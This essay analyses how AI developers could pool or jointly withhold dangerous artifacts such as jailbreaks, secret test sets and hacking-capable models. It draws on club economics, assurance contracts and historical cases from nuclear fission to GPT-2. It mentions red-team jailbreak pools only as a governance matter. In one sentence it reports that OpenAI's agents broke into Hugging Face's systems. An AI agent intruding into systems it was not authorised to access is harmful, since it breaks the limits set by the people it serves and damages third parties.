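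Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026, based on an index that combines many tests. Its *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber capabilities alone at 6 to 7 months as of October, so the lead may last longer in hacking than in most other skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost half compared with private ones. If Epoch AI's index has the same bias, the four-month lag could be closer to eight. But the post adds that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make those models look worse than they are.

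At the June hearing, Meserole said that the gap used to be 12 to 18 months and had shrunk to "four to six months, something like that" (*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, Hendrix's transcript, 2026). He was comparing American models with foreign ones, not closed models with open ones, and he didn't say which tests he had in mind. He thought distillation had contributed to the fall. His figure for the present agrees fairly well with the others, but the earlier one is an offhand estimate from the head of an organisation whose members want action against distillation. AISI's measurements also show a decline, but a much smaller one.

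The estimates rest largely on closed models that developers sold widely, so rivals could study and distil them. A model available only to vetted users may keep its lead for longer. Tests of Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart provide a little evidence for this. Moonshot announced K3 three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models.

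### Is it pointless to wait if others will release?

If a lead lasts only a few months, a developer may think that holding back costs it money and changes nothing. Qi recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when its safety measures fell behind, and that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals carried on. Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, told the June hearing that open models were only a couple of months behind and that the capabilities were "already out there". He thought wider access would favour defenders.

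This argument depends partly on whether anyone else will release. If four other firms each have a 10% chance of releasing, there is a 66% chance that all four hold back, in which case the fifth firm's choice determines whether the capability is released. With twenty other firms, the chance that all hold back is only 12%, so the argument is much stronger when there are many firms. It can also be self-fulfilling, because five firms that each expect the others to release will all release.

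But a release certain to come in six months still leaves six months for repairs. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner replied to Cable that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him they had used Mythos to find thousands of previously unknown weaknesses. He argued that the damage could have been enormous if attackers had gotten the model first. He didn't name the institutions, so nobody can check the number, but it fits what Anthropic and its partners have reported.

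But finding flaws doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them. Cable testified that two months after the announcement, only about 90 (6%) of the 1,500 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed through Mythos had a fix. At that pace, only about a fifth would have one after seven months. This is probably too pessimistic, since many of the reports were new and maintainers can fix the worst flaws first. Cable also said that AI could now rewrite software to remove whole classes of flaws in weeks, which used to take years. If so, a few months would help a good deal, provided that the people who maintain the software have a capable model then.

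Waiting has disadvantages for defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A defender that isn't on any developer's approved list may have nothing better than an open model. But the same article quotes a critic who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. A published fix can also help attackers, who may compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack machines still running the old version. The defensive window is therefore most useful to organisations that install fixes quickly, and a hospital that updates its systems twice a year could miss a four-month window entirely.

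## Rules for membership, contributions and release votes

Developers that want to share artifacts, or jointly withhold them, have to agree on who may join, what each member contributes, who holds the artifact, who decides on its release, how to check compliance, and what happens to a member that leaves. Each of these rules prevents some free-riding, but most also encourage a different kind.

### Who may join

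Founders can invite members one by one, admit any firm that meets a published standard, or ask a government to make membership compulsory. Invitation keeps the group small, so members can watch each other and leaks are less likely, but outsiders remain free to sell whatever the members hold back. Open admission brings in more of these outsiders, but also firms that mainly want access to what others contribute. Compulsory membership leaves no outsiders in the country, but firms forced to join will probably contribute as little as the rules allow.

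James Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, worked out how large a group should be. When a swimming club admits another member, everyone pays a smaller share of the costs, but the pool gets more crowded. The club should stop growing when the crowding from one more member would outweigh the savings.

For a secret test set, the risk of a leak is the equivalent of crowding. Suppose the members split the 60 it costs to build the set equally, each member has a 3% chance of leaking it, and a leak costs every member 100. The average cost to each member is about 36 with two members, 26 with five and 32 with ten. Five is the best size, because a sixth member would save each of the others 2 in building costs but add about 2.6 to their average loss from leaks.

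Joint withholding, by contrast, requires every developer with a similar model to take part, since any outsider can undo it by releasing its own. A consortium that does both might let a few members hold the hazardous material and many more vote on releases.

### What each member contributes

Members can contribute money, staff, artifacts or restraint. Money is the easiest to count. An equal fee keeps small firms out, while a fee based on sales lets them get the same benefits for less. Staff on loan bring unwritten knowledge, but a firm may lend the people it can most easily spare. Artifacts, such as jailbreaks, are the hardest to value. A neutral tester could score each jailbreak by how many members' models it works on, but this would reward firms more for finding weaknesses in their competitors' models than in their own.

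The simplest way to make firms contribute is to exclude those that don't. In the pool of five firms described earlier, a batch of jailbreaks costs 10 to produce and is worth 4 to every firm. If only contributors may see the other batches, a firm that stops contributing while the other four continue gets nothing instead of 16. A firm gains by contributing once two others do, because three batches are worth 12. With only one other contributor, it would lose 2, so exclusion doesn't help the pool get started. If an accident at one company damages the whole industry, members also harm themselves by leaving a rival's model vulnerable, and the rival may doubt that they will exclude it.

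A government or foundation can also match contributions. If it funds one extra batch for every batch a firm supplies, the firm gets back 8 for the 10 it puts in, still a loss. The sponsor has to fund more than one and a half extra batches for each batch the firm supplies before the firm gets back more than it puts in. Matching also gives firms an incentive to relabel work they were going to do anyway as contributions.

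Refunds are useful when an artifact needs a minimum number of contributions. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed a fund that returns everyone's money if it misses its target. Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, proposed that a fund that misses its target should also pay a bonus to everyone who pledged. In the earlier example, a hazardous test set needed three contributors out of five, cost each contributor 10 and was worth 15 to every firm. The table shows how much a firm gains or loses by pledging.

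| Other firms that pledge | No refund | Refund | Refund plus a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or one | −10 | 0 | +1 |
| Two | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Three or four | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A refund removes the danger of pledging too early, but a firm that expects the others not to pledge still has no reason to do so. With the bonus, failure is never a stable outcome, because some firm can always gain by adding its pledge. In both cases, each firm would still prefer to be one of the two that pay nothing. If the firms can't talk, and each pledges with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between pledging and not, they build the test set about 30% of the time with a refund and 38% with the bonus.

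Tabarrok's contract works much better if everyone has to sign. Suppose a sponsor asks each of the five firms for 6, which covers the total cost of 30, and promises 1 to every firm that signs if any of the others refuses. A firm that refuses gets nothing, while a firm that signs gets 9 if the other four sign and 1 if any of them refuses. Signing is the best choice whatever the others do, so all five sign and the sponsor never pays a bonus. Economists call such a choice *dominant*, hence the name of the contract.

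The weakness is that a single firm can now block the project. If one firm values the test set at only 3, it will refuse to pay 6, and the sponsor will owe the other four firms a total of 4. The sponsor therefore needs to know roughly what the set is worth to each firm. Bagnoli and Lipman's theory also assumes that people know each other's valuations. In their version, firms choose how much to pledge. If all five pledge 6, any firm that pledges less stops the project and gives up a net gain of 9, but a split in which three firms pay 10 each and two pay nothing is just as stable.

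In laboratory experiments, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early Refund Bonuses Increase Successful Crowdfunding*, found that bonuses could raise the success rate of fundraising campaigns by 50% or more. But their participants pledged money, which is worth the same whoever gives it. So a dominant assurance contract could pay for a shared testing laboratory, but it can't stop a firm from contributing useless test questions.

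### Who holds the artifact

If every member keeps a copy, each can use the artifact without asking permission, but one careless member can leak it. A member could also secretly train its model on a shared test set to get better scores. If one member stores the artifact for the rest, the others can free-ride on what it spends on security. The host can also see what they use the artifact for, or cut them off.

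A neutral organisation could keep a test set on its own computers, run it on each member's model and report only the scores, so that nobody could train on the questions. However, members would have to give an outsider access to unreleased models. They would also have to pay for the organisation, so the free-rider problem would return as a dispute over fees.

*How to Share a Secret* (Adi Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it and any two learn nothing about it. A consortium could also encrypt a model's weights and split the key this way, so that no release could happen without three members' consent. But the developer that trained the model probably still has the original, and the protection ends once the members decrypt a copy.

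### Who decides on release

The members can let anyone release an artifact, vote on it, or leave the decision to an outside board. Voting protects against individual mistakes, as the earlier calculations showed, but only if the members study the question before they vote. In a majority vote among five firms, one firm's vote matters only if the other four are split evenly. If each of the four judges correctly 90% of the time, this happens in about 5% of votes. A firm that pays for a careful evaluation will therefore rarely change the result, so it may prefer to copy another firm's vote. The consortium can reduce this free-riding by counting a firm's vote only if the firm has first submitted its own evaluation without seeing the others.

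Firms also have commercial interests in release votes. A company three months from finishing a similar model gains if members vote to delay a release by three months. Weighting votes by contributions encourages members to contribute but gives the richest firms the most control. Under a unanimity rule, any member can demand something in return for its consent. An outside board avoids most of these conflicts, though it relies on the developers for information and probably for salaries.

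The founders also have to choose what happens if the members can't agree. If an artifact stays secret until they vote to release it, a minority may be able to block release for years. If it becomes public after six months unless they vote to keep it secret for longer, anyone who favours release can wait for the deadline.

### Checking compliance and leaving

Members left to report their own violations may hide them, and letting competitors inspect each other exposes trade secrets. Most proposals therefore use outside auditors, but an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random,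 paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Auditing an AI developer is harder than measuring factory pollution, but a consortium could easily copy the payment rules.

Deposits can make up for infrequent checks. A firm in the jailbreak pool gains 6 by skipping a contribution. If auditors have a one in four chance of catching it, the threat of losing a deposit of 25 is enough to deter it, provided the firm cares only about the average result.

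A member that can leave at any time may download everything and go, and the consortium can't take back what the member has learned, such as how a jailbreak works. The consortium can limit this by providing artifacts gradually, keeping a deposit for a year after a member leaves, and requiring the member to keep secrets permanently. But strict rules also discourage firms from joining. The notice period is especially important in an agreement to withhold a model, because if a departing firm has to wait 90 days before selling the model, defenders get at least that much more time to fix vulnerabilities.

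### The aircraft patent pool

When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Wright-Martin and Curtiss companies held patents that other aircraft manufacturers feared infringing. The government pressed for a solution, and the manufacturers formed an association whose members could use each other's aircraft patents. A member paid $200 for each plane it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this, Curtiss received $40, and the association kept $25. The payments to each company were to stop when it had received $2 million or its patents expired (George Bittlingmayer, *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, 1988).

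These rules handled the existing patents well. The association paid the firms that contributed the most, and counting planes was much easier than judging a jailbreak is. A manufacturer that stayed outside risked a lawsuit, so exclusion was a serious threat. The government was also by far the largest customer and wanted the pool to work.

The pool gave its members less reason to invent. They generally had to license later patents to each other without extra payment, although arbitrators could award compensation for an exceptional one. An inventor therefore bore the cost of a discovery that its rivals could use, much as a developer does in the jailbreak pool. The government eventually sued, arguing that the agreement discouraged research, and the pool ended in 1975. Aircraft had improved greatly by then, so the damage can't have been severe.

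Historians also disagree about how badly the industry needed the pool. *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-up* (Katznelson and Howells, 2015) argues that the patents had not been blocking production and that the government used the pool to get the technology cheaply. Either way, patents are already public, so sharing them reveals no secrets. The case is good evidence that paying contributors works, but it doesn't show that competitors will share what they could have kept secret.

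### SEMATECH

SEMATECH comes closer to a pool of secrets. Fourteen American chipmakers that were losing business to Japanese competitors founded it in 1987 to improve their manufacturing. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a yearly minimum of $1 million and maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department roughly matched their fees, adding about $100 million a year. Members also sent engineers to work at the consortium's plant in Austin, Texas.

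The minimum and maximum fees favoured large firms. A company with $50 million in sales paid 2% of its sales, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. This may be one reason many small chipmakers stayed out.

SEMATECH's members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were reluctant to reveal their best methods to each other, so the consortium turned increasingly to helping the companies that make chipmaking equipment. Better equipment helped every member without requiring any of them to reveal secrets. But non-members could buy the equipment too, so they benefited without paying the membership fee. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris followed. Some critics of the new direction thought members could spend the money better on their own research.

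In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH members with other American chipmakers and found that membership reduced the members' research spending by about $300 million a year in total, more than SEMATECH's annual budget. Spending should have fallen if SEMATECH saved firms from repeating each other's work, and risen if it committed them to useful research that they would otherwise have left to others.

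Irwin and Klenow took the fall in members' research spending as evidence that they were sharing work. They therefore doubted that the consortium needed a subsidy, since firms will pay for something that saves them money. SEMATECH stopped taking federal money after 1996 and carried on, which supports their view. But spending would also fall if each member were relying on the others to do the research, and it is hard to tell these explanations apart using the estimate. Firms also chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in other ways.

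A similar fall in safety research would be more worrying, because while five chipmakers lose little by running one experiment instead of five, AI developers would lose the independent tests that help them find each other's mistakes.

### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

Only one of the main proposals for AI provides for sharing capabilities themselves. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearinghouse within the US government, called the coordinator. A developer or independent researcher who finds that a model has a dangerous ability would report it to the coordinator, which would pass important reports to defenders, such as government agencies and other AI companies, before the public hears about them. For example, if a developer discovers before release that its model is good at hacking, the government and AI developers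 could use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

The reports contain evidence about capabilities, not copies of the models. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to work with the defending agencies to identify capabilities that would help those agencies, and to share the capabilities through the same system. The clearinghouse could therefore support a pool, but its rules don't require any developer to hand over a model.

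Reporting has a free-rider problem because a firm that reports a danger attracts attention to its own model, while everyone benefits from the warning. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that finders have several reasons not to report, and recommend stronger reporting requirements alongside voluntary reports. Such requirements depend on a clear definition of a dual-use capability, and many of the experts they interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. Companies may send the coordinator too many trivial reports if they fear punishment for staying silent, or report too little if they are unsure of their legal protection. The proposal also built on a reporting requirement in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so compulsory reporting would need a new legal basis.

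### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a form of joint withholding in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work, and the other developers pause related work when they learn of the failure. The developers then study the danger, add safeguards, and resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

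Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure, so a firm can ignore the scheme if it can tolerate bad publicity. Developers could instead sign an agreement to pause under certain conditions, which binds only the signatories. They could also hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. In the strongest version, the law requires developers to run the tests and pause when necessary. This also binds non-signatories, at least in countries that pass such a law.

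A firm has less to lose by reporting a dangerous result if all developers pause together. Suppose it loses 10 if it pauses alone, because customers go to its rivals, but only 3 if everyone pauses. It still loses 3, so it may prefer to hide the result or avoid running the test, unless somebody else does the testing. Notifying other developers can also be risky, because every developer learns that the capability is achievable, and one that has not joined the scheme may start trying to build it. Alaga and Schuett also see antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

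### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a self-regulatory body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, The Information reported in September 2026. It would set standards, but the reported plans do not require members to share a model, a jailbreak or a list of flaws. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed a body that would test models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to Constantin (2026), *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. He expected that most of the money would have to come from industry, The Straits Times reported.

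李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should meet their existing promises, and certify auditors. The planners hadn't decided whether it should also test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does, but some planners thought it lacked the resources.

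The plan resolves few of the questions founders must settle. 李 reports that the membership rules were undecided and that the planners didn't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though a sufficiently capable model could come under the standards later. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the enforcement powers were also unclear.

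The comparison with FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is rather weak, because a developer that left the new Authority could keep selling its models. FINRA is a private body, but US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join it. It can fine or expel its members, and an expelled broker can no longer deal with the public. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

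The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. 李 reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected publicly. The White House then told the companies to agree within the industry first. The Straits Times quotes the head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accusing the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, but standards that only the richest developers can afford to meet would keep competitors out.

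Reports also differ on whether the Authority exists. The headline of Infobae's *Google, OpenAI y Anthropic crean un organismo para vigilar la seguridad* (2026) says the companies are creating it, but the article says it has no legal statute or defined means of enforcement, and puts the formal launch in late 2026 or early 2027. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser, to run it, whereas 李 says they hadn't formally contacted some of the candidates. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was still proposing "a starting point" for shared safety standards. The Authority therefore probably hadn't begun work by early December.

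Two other agreements are further along and easy to confuse with the Authority. In late September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports.

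In November, ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, signed a declaration in Paris. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, they promised to allow some independent testing, disclose their models' capabilities and risks, and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta didn't sign, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. Disclosing that a model can break into a hospital network may help the hospital prepare, but neither agreement obliges a developer to give the hospital or another developer the model, which could find the network's vulnerabilities.

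## Joint publication decisions in physics, biology and early language models

AI developers have little experience of deciding together whether to release something dangerous. Physicists and biologists have more, and they faced several of the same problems, including rivals who might publish first.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

In December 1938, scientists in Berlin split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York, realized that if each splitting atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the chain reaction might power a bomb. He wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their measurements from Germany.

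On 2 February 1939 Leo Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot-Curie that physicists should discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a more tentative letter, in which Szilard wrote that steps should perhaps be taken and that he would cable if anyone agreed on any. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot-Curie about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March the French group announced in *Nature* that splitting uranium did release neutrons.

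Szilard, Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia had just found the same thing. Fermi thought secrecy violated scientific morality, but he accepted a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Once the French paper appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the crucial figure, the number of neutrons released per fission. He also argued that silence would force the French to give in, because Columbia could free-ride on their published results while withholding its own.

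On 31 March his allies cabled Paris with a definite plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. The plan would have created a club good while protecting contributors' credit. Two prominent British physicists backed it, the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping, and a group in Washington promised to hold back future papers. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist involved, went along with it despite his doubts.

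Joliot-Curie refused, for several reasons according to Weart. He believed in open science, and he feared losing the credit for his discoveries and the money to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that every laboratory would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. A news agency had added to his doubts by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery. The US government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, instead attributes his refusal to a letter that appeared in the *Physical Review* because it had been submitted before all the Americans joined. Weart used the participants' papers and interviews, so his version is probably more reliable. In both versions, Joliot-Curie had reason to think the Americans weren't keeping their own agreement.

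On 22 April, *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Weart credits it with prompting official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

After war broke out in September 1939, British, French and German physicists stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the United States continued, apart from a few whom Szilard persuaded to hold back. At a senior colleague's request, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that pointed towards plutonium. But in June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process Turner had described. They hadn't noticed the connection to fission, so appealing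 to their conscience would not have stopped them.

By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was writing to journal editors to propose a better system. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about publishing, he circulated them to a subcommittee of six, and he told the editors whether to print them. Szilard had suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications. Breit instead promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates. The system was voluntary, and Smyth reports that it worked very well. It also became easier to run as physicists moved into war work and had less to publish. TIME noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

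Historians disagree about how much this secrecy achieved. Later in 1940 German physicists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), considers the error less important, because another German physicist had traced the problem to impurities and the army considered pure carbon too expensive. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of research by an AI safety institute, Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but it was far behind for other reasons. The silence also attracted attention. In 1942, as David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed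 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission and warned Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that a laboratory might accidentally create a bacterium that spread cancer genes or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The biologists also called for an international meeting and government guidelines.

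The methods were simple, so any competent laboratory could have broken the moratorium. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans already had. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard colleagues call the moratorium a "closed shop", in which the Americans would go on exploring their early results while everyone else waited.

There is no good evidence that they did, but some of them were protecting a commercial lead. In November 1974, four months into the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique. The named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that few of their colleagues knew about the application, and that Stanford's own licensing manager worried about how it would look when Stanford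 scientists were telling others to "go slow". The patent covered experiments that Cohen and Boyer had already done, so it didn't break the moratorium, but two of the people asking for restraint stood to gain an advantage that the moratorium didn't affect.

In February 1975, about 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, in California. They recommended resuming most experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier work. The precautions ranged from ordinary hospital-laboratory practice to airtight cabinets, and included weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan calls the pause the classic example of a true moratorium, because scientists stopped while they worked out rules and then started again.

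The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into rules by making them a condition of funding. An NIH committee met the day after the conference and began drafting guidelines. According to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), they were compulsory from 1976 for every institution that took NIH money. The government withheld $162,283 of funding after a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on patients abroad without permission in 1980, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982).

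Companies faced no such threat. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 NIH gave companies a way to comply voluntarily, and some states and cities passed their own laws. The guidelines heavily restricted cloning natural human genes, but Boyer's company, Genentech, found a legal way around them. Its partners built an artificial insulin gene, and the company won the race to make human insulin in bacteria.

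Even institutions that depended on grants did not always follow the NIH rules. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that the researchers discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working with the clones. Cook-Deegan writes that they learned of it on 1 March and destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. This account makes the breach look much more innocent. The university investigated only after rumours had spread. Yi also cites an observer in Boyer's laboratory, who found that among young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

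Many people regard Asilomar as a success, and *Trust in Science* describes it as a precedent for later calls to restrict gene editing. The same article quotes Berg's recollection that scientists feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". They therefore had a private reason to cooperate, like companies that adopt voluntary standards to avoid legislation. Critics complain that the organisers discussed only technical risks and excluded the public. At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organisers, set aside military uses. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) suggests that the discussion of that threat would have been better if Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, had attended.

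The omission was serious because the Soviet Union was then secretly beginning to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Asilomar is therefore fairly good evidence that scientists will accept a short delay to prevent accidents, but poor evidence that a voluntary agreement can restrain anyone who wants a weapon.

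### H5N1 influenza, 2011–13

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between humans. In 2011 two teams with American government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. Publication might help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in the wild, but it might also help someone make a weapon.

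The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results at this stage because of possible misuse. The board had no legal power over the journals, so either could have ignored its advice.

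In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They extended it, and it lasted a year. They defended the safety and importance of their research even as they paused it (Epstein 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The pause covered new experiments, not the two disputed papers, which were already written.

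According to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, the board's plan depended on giving the full details to researchers who needed them. Somebody would have had to vet those researchers, send them the details and take the blame for a leak. One board member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction was unworkable because there was no good international mechanism for this and "no agency was willing to take it on", though in 2012 every agency could see the value of having someone do it. Biologists have since arranged controlled access to some toxin-screening data.

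Opposition was also growing abroad, and in February 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries, meeting at the World Health Organization in Geneva, called for full publication. In March the board examined revised papers with more information about how the viruses spread and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The official reason was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. Berns's remark suggests that the failure of redaction mattered too, but the evidence doesn't show which reason mattered more. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his revised paper to *Science*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

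In February 2013, the US health department made a more lasting change by setting seven conditions for funding similar H5N1 research. Officials above the agency awarding the grant would review each proposal and could refuse it. One condition was that the researchers expected to share their results widely, so the government was now deciding about publication before anyone did the experiment. This avoids having to suppress a finished paper, but officials must predict what an experiment will reveal. Epstein adds that even the 2024 version of the policy applied only to government-funded research.

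### GPT-2, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text for several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters compared with the full model's 1.5 billion. OpenAI made this decision alone, but the delay would work only if other developers also held back.

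OpenAI released the model in stages, publishing a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases it watched for misuse and gave larger versions to research partners at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) describes this work. The Cornell researchers found that readers rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public. This small difference suggested that releasing the full model would add little danger.

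OpenAI had published enough about its method for others to copy it. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained his own version and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he changed his mind, partly because he didn't want to undermine the first attempt at a cautious release. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer scientists from Brown University, published a replica of the full-sized model. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 and argued that anyone with that much money could do the same.

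OpenAI said that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so most of them apparently held back. But one group's release was enough to make such a model public, an example of the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI published the full model ten weeks later, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The lack of strong evidence could mean that the delay gave people time to prepare or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Today developers of the strongest closed models usually keep the weights and sell access through their own servers, while developers of open models tend to publish each finished model in one step.

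### Comparing the cases

The table separates the two attempts at secrecy about fission, because one failed and the other largely succeeded.

| Case | Who had to cooperate | How a defection would come to light | Control over defectors | Could an outsider reproduce the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A few laboratories in several countries | Publication | None over the French | Yes; Paris and Columbia made the same discovery within weeks |
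| Fission, 1940 | American authors and editors | Publication | Journal editors | In principle, but German physicists got carbon wrong |
| Recombinant DNA | Every laboratory with the technique | Publication or rumour | Grants, from 1976 | Yes, easily |
| H5N1 | Two teams and two journals | Publication | Future grants only | Yes, with a specialised laboratory |
| GPT-2 | Anyone with enough computing power | A public download | None | Yes, for about $50,000 |

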